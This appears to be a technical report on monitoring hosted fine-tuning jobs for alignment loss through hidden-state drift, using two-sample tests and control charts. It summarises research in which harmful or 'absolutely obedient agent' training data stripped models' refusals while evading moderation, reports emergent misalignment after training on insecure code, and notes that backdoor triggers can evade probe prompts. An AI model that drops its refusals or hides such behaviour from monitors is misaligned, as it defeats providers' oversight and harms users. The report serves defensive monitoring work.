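# Detecting alignment loss in hosted fine-tuning jobs from drift in hidden states

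## Hosted fine-tuning and how it can undo alignment

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads training data and a provider trains, stores and serves the resulting language model. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, often on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one task, such as sorting support tickets or writing database queries. The provider starts from an aligned model, one it has trained to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with harms such as fraud or weapons. Fine-tuning can weaken this trained behaviour, an effect referred to here as alignment loss. The cause can be malicious data, careless data, or data in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

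Providers don't usually repeat safety training after a customer's fine-tuning job. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, point out that the expensive learning from human feedback happens once, on the base model, and that the provider then implicitly assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, add that safety training after the job may worsen the model's performance on the task the customer paid for. The provider is still responsible for the result because the model runs on its servers.

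OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft sells a similar service and says it has hundreds of customers for its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

### One job from upload to release

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a typical job. The customer uploads a text file with one example conversation per line, each containing a user's message and the answer the model should learn to give. Ten examples are enough to start. The customer picks the base model, which may be one they have fine-tuned before, and can set the batch size (the number of examples per weight update), a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and a random seed.

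Research on hosted fine-tuning often assumes that customers have limited control over the job. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, for example, users control only the data. But training settings matter too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged refusals more, even when the data were harmless.

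Before training starts, the service checks the format of the customer's training file and screens its content. Microsoft fails the job if the file contains harmful material above a set severity. The provider can read everything the customer sent at this stage, though privacy and intellectual property concerns make close reading awkward.

Then the training loop begins. The model predicts the answers in a batch of examples, the trainer measures the error (the loss), and an update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. By default, Microsoft sets the batch size to 0.2% of the examples, which gives about 500 updates per epoch for most file sizes. The customer sees the loss and the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly. The provider also has the weights after every update and can run any text through them.

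The service saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that step, at the end of each epoch. A provider could save more often, and may have to in order to detect drift during a job, because a one-epoch job yields only one scheduled checkpoint, at the end. Jobs are also short, usually taking minutes to hours. The sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* finished about fifteen minutes after it was created.

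The last step is release. The provider tests the finished model, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any of 13 safety categories. A customer who has fine-tuned a closed model then receives a model name to send requests to, but not the weights.

### Hidden states and LoRA

A language model turns each token of a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for the token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is widely used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

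To choose the next token, the model rescales the last layer's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. After a harmful request, the hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore already determines whether the model favors opening with "I'm sorry" or "Sure". *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this preference as the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliance tokens. A positive margin means that the model favors refusal.

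A provider could watch hidden states more generally by running a fixed set of probe prompts through the original model and each checkpoint, then comparing the resulting vectors. The change in these vectors is called representation drift. Its simplest measure is the average straight-line distance between each prompt's old and new vectors.

How the weights change depends on the method. Full fine-tuning alters all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft's service uses, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. Where a layer used to multiply its input by a matrix W, it now multiplies by

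W + (α/r)·BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, r is the narrow dimension that they share, and α is a fixed scaling number. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 32, the trainer adjusts 262,144 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. The provider can keep one copy of the big model and a small add-on for each customer. Freezing W does not freeze the hidden states, however. The added product changes what the layer computes, so a monitor has something to read under either method.

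### Three kinds of customer

A customer's harmless data can weaken a model's alignment. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after. In 2026, Guo and colleagues confirmed the effect on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it answered 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%.

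That second figure probably overstates the danger to a hosted service, because the same run lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 13 points, and few paying customers would accept that. With LoRA, the model kept its MMLU score and answered only 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples. But the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples, so LoRA mostly delays the problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise reports weaker refusals in two models after LoRA training on school mathematics problems.

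Screening for harmful examples does little to stop fine-tuning on harmless data from undoing alignment, since there are none to find. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signal looked least like that of openly harmful data. After full fine-tuning on these examples, the model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 chosen at random.

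**A customer may not know that their data contain harmful examples.** For instance, a firm might train on its own chat logs without reading them. Huang and colleagues consider such accidents more common than attacks. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Surgery* that after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, 15.1% of a model's answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. The figure was 21.0% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 27.6% when 10% were. The careless customer's model thus differs from the harmless customer's in degree, which makes it hard to draw a clear line between them.

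**A customer who intends harm.** Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. This cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of replies graded most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, five weight updates with the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. They also wrote ten conversations with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, but after ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was 87.3%.

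Researchers use the term "harmful fine-tuning" for training a model on data that contains harmful examples, whether the customer included them by accident or on purpose.

Lost refusals are only one form of alignment loss. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying it was willing to harm people. They called this broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as teaching material. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team picked afterwards for interesting behaviour, and about 6% of the time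 on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The result replicated on GPT-4o. Among the open models, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested, although those test questions were closer to the training data. Someone might run such a job without harmful intent, for example to produce convincing bad advice for examining medical students. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn that a provider may struggle to spot such a job from its data alone.

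### What the loss curve leaves out, and what tests cost

There is little reason to expect a loss of alignment to show up in the training loss, which both parties already watch. The training loss is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the customer's own examples, so it falls as the model gives those answers more probability. Unless the examples include harmful requests with refusals, no term in the average depends on how the model handles such requests.

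In experiments, task performance has not reliably shown when fine-tuning undoes alignment. Huang and colleagues mixed increasing shares of harmful data into a sentiment-labelling task and found that accuracy barely changed while harmful answers multiplied. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout their insecure-code runs. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint at which they still behaved normally. Across all runs, task progress and alignment had a correlation close to zero. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment held until step 8 of 40 and then dropped sharply. With medical advice, misalignment came much earlier, at about 39% of task progress, so it did not begin at a fixed point in learning the task.

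A provider can also compute the model's loss on alignment data, which pairs harmful questions with safe answers. Huang and colleagues found that this loss rises with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The provider has to measure it separately on this additional text, because the customer's loss curve does not include it.

The direct way to detect alignment loss is to ask the model harmful questions and read the answers. For each model they tested, Schreiber and Goldstein generated three answers to each of 240 prompts and had a second model score all 720. Doing this at eight checkpoints would mean generating and grading 5,760 answers for a single job. Generation is slow because each token of an answer takes a separate pass through the network, while reading the hidden states of a prompt takes one pass and no grader.

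One set of questions may not be enough, either. Of 15 cases in which insecure code damaged a model, only five showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a provider testing for one could miss the other. Schreiber and Goldstein also found only moderate agreement between two graders. Behavioural tests are still needed, and researchers use them to judge any signal that takes less work to collect, but these problems explain why a provider would rather run them once, at the end, than every few minutes.

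### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector that scores each job and raises an alarm above some threshold can miss a job that lost alignment or flag one that didn't. For illustration, suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs and 50 of them lose alignment.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jobs that lost alignment | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe jobs | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe jobs that the detector flags, in this example 95 of 950, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous jobs that it misses, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The chance that a given alarm is wrong is much higher than either rate, at 95 in 135, or about 70%, because safe jobs far outnumber dangerous ones.

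A false alarm rate that looks low per checkpoint can be too high per job for the detector to be useful. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of safe checkpoints and each job has ten, about 10% of safe jobs will set off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous jobs but also flags more safe ones, so researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random dangerous job a higher score than a random safe one. If two dangerous jobs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the dangerous job has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have too high a false positive rate at the threshold a provider would use.

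Hidden states look like a promising source for such a score. In Huang and colleagues' sentiment experiments, drift on safety prompts grew with the share of harmful data. But Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, the middle of the network still carried the signal for refusal, and the last layer accounted for most of the change in behaviour. Averaging over all layers might therefore dilute the last layer's drift. Any job that teaches a model something also moves its hidden states, so the question is whether a provider can use that movement, while the job is still running, to distinguish a model that is losing its alignment from one that is only learning its task.

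## Statistical theory: testing whether hidden states have moved

A provider that wants to judge a job by its hidden states needs to measure how far they have moved and decide whether that is too far. Statisticians make the second decision with a hypothesis test. The provider states a null hypothesis, for instance that two sets of vectors come from the same distribution, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The provider rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is false.

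### Mean shifts and Hotelling's T-squared

Suppose the provider has 115 probe prompts and, for each, reads the hidden state at the last token from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Let xᵢ be the vector from the original model for prompt i, yᵢ the vector from the checkpoint, and dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. Each vector has 4,096 numbers. The average of the dᵢ is the mean shift d̄, and its length ‖d̄‖ is about the simplest drift statistic.

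The length of the mean shift can be much smaller than the average distance between old and new vectors. If the hidden states for half the prompts move by some vector v and the other half move by −v, the average distance is the length of v but the mean shift is zero. The length of the mean shift therefore measures only the movement shared across prompts.

A provider that can guess the direction in which alignment loss will move the hidden states can test that direction alone. It picks a unit vector w, such as the normalized difference between the model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and computes w·d̄. Each prompt contributes a single number, w·dᵢ, so an ordinary t-test works. This removes most unrelated movement, because a shift in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any fixed w. But the test will miss alignment loss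 that moves the hidden states in some other direction.

Neither statistic allows for how much hidden states normally vary from prompt to prompt. A shift of 1 is trivial in a coordinate that ranges over hundreds and remarkable in one that barely moves. Hotelling's T², which dates from 1931, corrects for this:

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two sample means, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and S is the pooled sample covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to movement in directions where the hidden states usually vary little than in directions where they vary a lot.

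With 115 prompts, S has no inverse. The provider estimates it from 230 vectors after subtracting two means, so its rank is at most 228. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that leaves at least 3,868 independent directions in which the estimated variance is zero, and computing T² would require dividing by zero. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, note that the test also performs poorly when the dimension is slightly below the sample size, so the provider would need several thousand probe prompts to use T² in its original form.

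Statisticians have several ways around this. Bai and Saranadasa replaced S with the identity matrix, which turns T² back into the squared length of the mean shift. Srivastava and Du kept only the diagonal of S, so their statistic rescales each coordinate by its own variance and ignores correlations. According to Lopes and colleagues, both tests lose power when coordinates are correlated or when a few of them account for most of the variance, as is probably true of hidden states.

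Shrinkage keeps the correlations. *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) gives a version for a single sample, which suits the differences dᵢ:

d̄ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ d̄, with λ > 0

where S is now the covariance of the differences. Adding λ gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists. A large λ makes the statistic behave like plain length, while a small one puts enormous weight on directions in which the sample happened to show no variation.

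Lopes and colleagues instead project the data into fewer dimensions. They fill a k × 4,096 matrix with random normal numbers, multiply every vector by it, and compute T² on the resulting k-dimensional vectors. They recommend a k of about half of n₁ + n₂ − 2, so k is 114 here. The test then has an exact threshold for normally distributed data, but a different random matrix can give a different result. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) addresses this by drawing many matrices and combining their p-values. A provider would want a method like this, because an alarm that depended on a random seed would be hard to justify to a customer.

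### Maximum mean discrepancy

The distribution of hidden states can change while its mean stays the same. The states might spread out, or split into two clusters as a model begins to accept some harmful requests and refuses others more firmly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), described in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt et al., 2012), can detect such changes. It finds the function, within a large class of smooth functions, whose average differs most between the two distributions, and uses that difference as the distance between them.

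In practice nobody has to carry out the search. The provider picks a kernel k(x, y), which is a measure of similarity between two vectors, and the squared distance becomes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. In words, it is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity across groups. For samples of sizes m and n, the unbiased estimate is

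MMD²ᵤ = (1/(m(m−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each point's comparison with itself, because including it would inflate the estimate. The estimate can therefore be negative, even though the true squared distance is never negative.

In a small example, the original model gives the points 0 and 1, the checkpoint gives 2 and 3, and the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x−y)²/2) measures the similarity between points. Points one apart have similarity exp(−0.5) = 0.607, points two apart have 0.135, and points three apart have 0.011.

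- Within the first pair, the average similarity is 0.607. It is the same within the second.
- Across the pairs, the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so the average similarity is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.
- MMD²ᵤ = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

To judge whether 0.77 is large, the provider can run a permutation test. If both pairs came from the same distribution, the labels "original" and "checkpoint" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the four points into pairs would have been just as likely. Only two other divisions exist:

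| Division | MMD²ᵤ |
|---|---:|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (observed) | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The observed division gives the largest value of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. With two points per side, the p-value can never be lower than this, however far apart the pairs lie. With four points per side, there are 35 divisions, so the p-value can be as low as 1/35, or about 0.029. With 115 per side, there are too many divisions to list, so the provider shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and checks whether the observed value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

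Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution. With 115 vectors in each sample and a 5% significance level, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.65 for MMD²ᵤ, while the true MMD² with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed 2. Zhu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, describe such thresholds as loose in general, and a provider that relied on them would miss many real shifts in hidden states.

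### Choosing a kernel

The kernel determines which changes MMD can register. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y, MMD is exactly the length of the mean shift, and so it misses everything the mean shift misses. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", which means that the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. That is a guarantee about infinite data. With 115 prompts, a good deal depends on the kernel's bandwidth γ, the distance over which similarity fades:

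k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²)

The worked example used γ = 1. Suppose a provider kept that value for hidden states whose 4,096 coordinates each have a variance of 1. Two such vectors are about 90 apart, so their similarity is around exp(−4,096), which a computer rounds to zero. Every term in the estimate is then zero, and the test has no power.

The usual remedy is the median heuristic, which sets γ to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. This would be about 90 here. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) calls it a safe choice in many circumstances, though little theory explains why. It has some support in high dimensions. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) cites experiments on mean shifts in which power was poor when the bandwidth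 grew more slowly than the square root of the dimension. The median heuristic's bandwidth grows in proportion to that square root.

With such a wide bandwidth, and with nearly all pairs of points about equally far apart, the Gaussian kernel is close to linear in squared distance over the relevant range. MMD² is then roughly proportional to the squared length of the mean shift, so the test offers little advantage over comparing the means directly. Consistent with this, *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that an MMD test did poorly when high-dimensional distributions differed only in variance. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows more generally that the power of kernel tests falls as dimensions are added, if the underlying difficulty of the problem is held fixed.

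The provider could instead tune the kernel for power. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes choosing the parameters that maximise a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared MMD divided by a measure of its sampling variation. But the provider has to tune and test on different prompts, which might leave 57 of the 115 for the test. With so small a sample, projecting the hidden states onto a few chosen directions before applying MMD seems more promising, though it again risks missing a shift in other directions.

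### Paired and unpaired designs

Gretton and colleagues assume that the two samples are independent. Hidden states from the same prompts are not, because xᵢ and yᵢ both depend heavily on prompt i. Ignoring this can hide a real shift when the differences between prompts are much larger than the shift. For example, three prompts might have one-dimensional hidden states of 0, 10 and 20 in the original model and 1, 11 and 21 in the checkpoint. If the provider pools all six values and shuffles them freely, 14 of the 20 possible labellings give a difference in means at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.70.

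In a paired design, the provider swaps labels only within a prompt, exchanging 0 with 1 or 10 with 11. Two of the eight patterns of swaps match the observed shift, so the p-value is 0.25, the lowest possible with three prompts. With ten prompts that all moved by 1, the p-value would be 2/1,024. A provider can use the same swaps to set a threshold for MMD.

Pairing also shows why it is odd to test for "no change". The original model computes the same vector each time it is given the same prompt, apart from rounding, so every dᵢ would be zero if training had left the weights unchanged. After one update the dᵢ are not zero, and the provider can see this without statistics.

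### Choosing the null hypothesis

Every fine-tune moves the hidden states, so the hypothesis of no change is false for both harmless and harmful jobs, and rejecting it cannot distinguish them. More data makes this worse because, as Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, a test with a large enough sample will reject any hypothesis of exact equality. A failure to reject does not show that two distributions are the same either, because the sample may have been too small.

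Their alternative is to name a margin θ, the largest distance D that still counts as unimportant, and build it into the null hypothesis. It can go in on either side:

| Null hypothesis | What rejection supports | What a failure to reject leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | The model changed | It may have changed too little for the sample to reveal |
| D ≤ θ | The model changed by more than the margin | It may still have changed by more |
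| D ≥ θ | The model changed by less than the margin | It may still have changed by less |

The last two rows differ in what the provider does when the evidence is inconclusive. If the null hypothesis is D ≤ θ, the provider lets a job through unless the evidence shows excessive drift, whereas if it is D ≥ θ, as in an equivalence test, the provider holds the job back until the evidence shows that the drift is small. Equivalence tests suit a cautious provider, but with few probe prompts they would hold back many harmless jobs. Liu and Gandy found that when the margin is small, an equivalence test based on a normal approximation declares equivalence too often, and that a bootstrap version, which resamples the data, avoids this but has less power.

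Where should θ come from? The natural source is the benign reference, the drift recorded on jobs known to be harmless. The provider can even skip the explicit margin and use ranks. If it has drift scores from N harmless jobs, the p-value for a new job is

p = (1 + number of harmless jobs that drifted at least as far) / (N + 1)

If two of 99 harmless jobs drifted at least as far as the new one, p is 0.03. The null hypothesis is now that the new job drifts like a harmless one, which is much closer to what the provider wants to know.

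Each job should count as one observation. Ninety-nine jobs with 115 prompts each yield 11,385 vectors, but vectors from the same job share data and training settings, so they provide little information about how much harmless jobs differ from one another. MMD can compare a large reference with a small new sample, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) extends the theory to allow this without discarding data to equalise the sample sizes, but this doesn't make vectors from the same job independent.

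The rank method also assumes that a harmless new job resembles the reference jobs. Drift depends on the number of updates, the learning rate, the training method and the task. If the reference jobs are all short and use English support tickets, a long, harmless job in Finnish may well drift further than any of them.

Testing many layers raises the false alarm rate, just as testing many checkpoints does. If the layers were independent, a provider that tested all 32 separately at the 5% level would flag about 81% of harmless jobs. The layers aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The provider can avoid this problem by taking the largest standardised drift across layers as a single score and ranking that score against the reference.

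### Evidence from tests on model outputs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows that a test of exact equality readily detects fine-tuning. The goal was to check whether companies that sell access to open models serve the published weights, so the test uses generated text, which customers can see, rather than hidden states. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models.

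Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples, at a low learning rate, and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. After a single epoch of 42 updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, whether the training data were Wikipedia text or code, which is unrelated to the test prompts. Hosted jobs usually run for more than 42 updates, and a provider reading hidden states observes the model more directly than they did, so low sensitivity is unlikely to limit a test on hidden states.

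Specificity, the ability to avoid flagging harmless cases, is harder to achieve. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ran Model Equality Testing on unchanged models. It raised no false alarms when they compared 36 models with themselves under identical conditions, but it flagged 67% of cases when they added a system prompt (standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's text) to otherwise unchanged models. The test had correctly detected a change in the distribution of text, but the auditors wanted to know whether the weights had changed. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate to 7% by comparing which of several equivalent tools a model chose, since system prompts seldom affect that choice. This suggests that changing what is measured can improve specificity more than improving the test.

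Gao and colleagues faced a mild form of the same problem when they audited companies that serve models. Some companies use reduced numerical precision, which the auditors considered acceptable, so they compared each service with two reference models and flagged it only if it differed significantly from both. They flagged 11 of 31 services. A host can't list every acceptable model, because there is no limit to the number of harmless fine-tunes and each differs from the others, so it needs to allow a margin of difference from its reference model.

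*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the distribution of toxicity scores for a model's answers has moved by more than a tolerance ε. The strictest ε was 0.0038, the distance that Llama-3 8B moved when only its sampling settings changed. With that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks, every time. The loosest ε was 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less.

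The second reference point proved to be a problem. The model furthest from the original, and the most toxic, was one of the five, trained on a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. Flagging it would arguably be right, because its answers had become more toxic. But the result weakens the assumption that a model trained to refuse less will be further from the original than one trained on everyday tasks, even on a scale chosen with harm in mind. Hidden-state drift has no built-in link to harm, so it could rank models even less usefully.

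### A proposal for thresholds without a reference

Collecting a benign reference takes substantial resources, and *Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need one. The method starts from directions in which the original model's hidden states have no component on a set of prompts. Any component that appears in these directions after fine-tuning must come from the change in weights. The main statistic is the share of the fine-tuned model's total squared hidden-state length that lies in these directions, and a formula gives the alarm threshold.

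The paper has no experiments, and its theory has problems. The threshold assumes that the coordinates of hidden states are independent normal noise of equal variance, which is true of neither the original model nor a harmless fine-tune of it. With one vector from each of 115 prompts, at least 3,981 of the 4,096 dimensions are silent, meaning the original model never used them on those prompts, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.98. An unchanged model scores zero, and the provider would get no alert until almost all of the hidden states' squared length had moved into silent dimensions, by which point the model would presumably be useless. Pandey also concludes in one theorem that leakage into silent dimensions forces the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the change to be positive, but the proof supports this only for the largest eigenvalue, and with 115 vectors the smallest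 is always zero.

Drift along silent directions may still be worth tracking as another statistic. The provider would have to calibrate it on harmless jobs, like any other drift statistic.

### Significance and safety

Suppose a job's drift is significant against a good benign reference, with p = 0.01. This means that about one harmless job in a hundred would drift at least this far. Since safe jobs far outnumber dangerous ones, most of the flagged jobs could still be harmless, so the p-value does not imply a 99% chance that the model has lost alignment. An unusual but harmless task can produce the same p-value as an attack.

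The size of the drift is only a rough guide to its consequences. In Gao and colleagues' data, the MMD between two services' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on a coding test differed. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both models failed the test in different ways.

A non-significant result is weaker evidence that hidden states have not moved than it may seem. Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ. In their example, an imitation of a distribution is made by sampling at random from a fixed list of m² draws from the original. More than half the time, a sample of m points from the imitation contains no repeats, and no test can then distinguish it from a sample of the original.

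The practical counterpart is a backdoor, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to catch such isolated changes. If none of the 115 ordinary probe prompts contains the trigger, the hidden states on them might look typical of a harmless job.

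## Statistical theory: raising an alarm during a training run

A two-sample test compares hidden states once. A provider watching a job would repeat the test at every checkpoint and could stop the job or return to an earlier checkpoint if the drift looked suspicious. Stopping early can still leave the customer with a model that does the task well. In five of seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the misalignment by stopping at a checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task performance.

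Each extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm. Factory statisticians faced this problem a century ago and developed control charts, which track a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its expected range.

### Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts

The provider computes zₜ, a job's standardised drift at checkpoint t, by subtracting the average drift of the benign reference jobs at that checkpoint and dividing by their standard deviation (sigma). A typical benign job has values near 0, and a value of 2 means the job has drifted two standard deviations further than the average benign job at the same checkpoint.

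Walter Shewhart's control chart, from the 1920s, is the simplest method. It raises an alarm when the latest value passes a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the mean, regardless of earlier values.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, from 1959, averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest value, the average is

Zₜ = 0.8 Zₜ₋₁ + 0.2 zₜ, with Z₀ = 0

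An average varies less than a single value, so its limit can be tighter. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) describes a version in which the alarm limit is a multiple of the standard deviation of Zₜ. For these weights, the standard deviation is √((0.2/1.8)(1 − 0.8²ᵗ)), and the multiple here is three.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess over an allowance k and never lets the total fall below zero:

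Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with S₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance makes the sum fall back towards zero during ordinary fluctuations, and the floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later rise. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a job whose drift climbs steadily might give these values:

| Checkpoint | Drift zₜ | EWMA (limit) | CUSUM |
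|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 (0.60) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.21 (0.77) | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.49 (0.86) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.81 (0.91) | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.13 (0.94) | 5.0 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts raise an alarm at the fifth checkpoint. A three-sigma Shewhart chart raises no alarm because no single value reaches 3.

### Average run length and detection delay

A significance level describes a single test, so for control charts statisticians use the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. They measure sensitivity by the detection delay, the expected number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

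*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives the general form of CUSUM, which adds up log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. For normal data whose mean rises from 0 to 1 while the variance stays at 1, this logarithm is x − 0.5. The chart in the table is therefore ideal for detecting a one-sigma shift if the values are independent. CUSUM is optimal in that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

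Flynn and Yoo also show that the average run length is at least exp(h), or about 55 checkpoints when h = 4. This bound is conservative, and a standard approximation gives about 340. After a one-sigma shift, the same approximation gives a delay of about eight checkpoints. A Shewhart chart adjusted to the same run length would take about 25. For a sudden three-sigma jump, both take about two.

These figures are why CUSUM is the usual choice for detecting small, lasting changes. They are less encouraging for fine-tuning, where a whole job may have only eight checkpoints.

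### Detectors for concept drift

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems have their own detectors for concept drift, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) defines as change over time in the statistical properties of data, compared with the data that trained the model. In that setting, a fixed model receives changing inputs, whereas a provider monitoring a fine-tuning job gives fixed probe prompts to a changing model. The detectors would run in either setting because they only process a stream of numbers.

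The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate p and its standard error s. It records their values, p_min and s_min, at the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when it exceeds p_min + 3s_min. DDM needs labels to determine whether each prediction was right. For alignment, this would mean generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, which a hidden-state monitor is meant to avoid.

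The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM that uses the running average of the stream as its baseline. Engineers often feed it error rates, but it accepts any number, so a provider could apply it to drift without needing labels. However, the running average is a poor baseline here because it rises along with the drift, so the statistic reaches only 1.06 on the five values in the table, with the same allowance and threshold.

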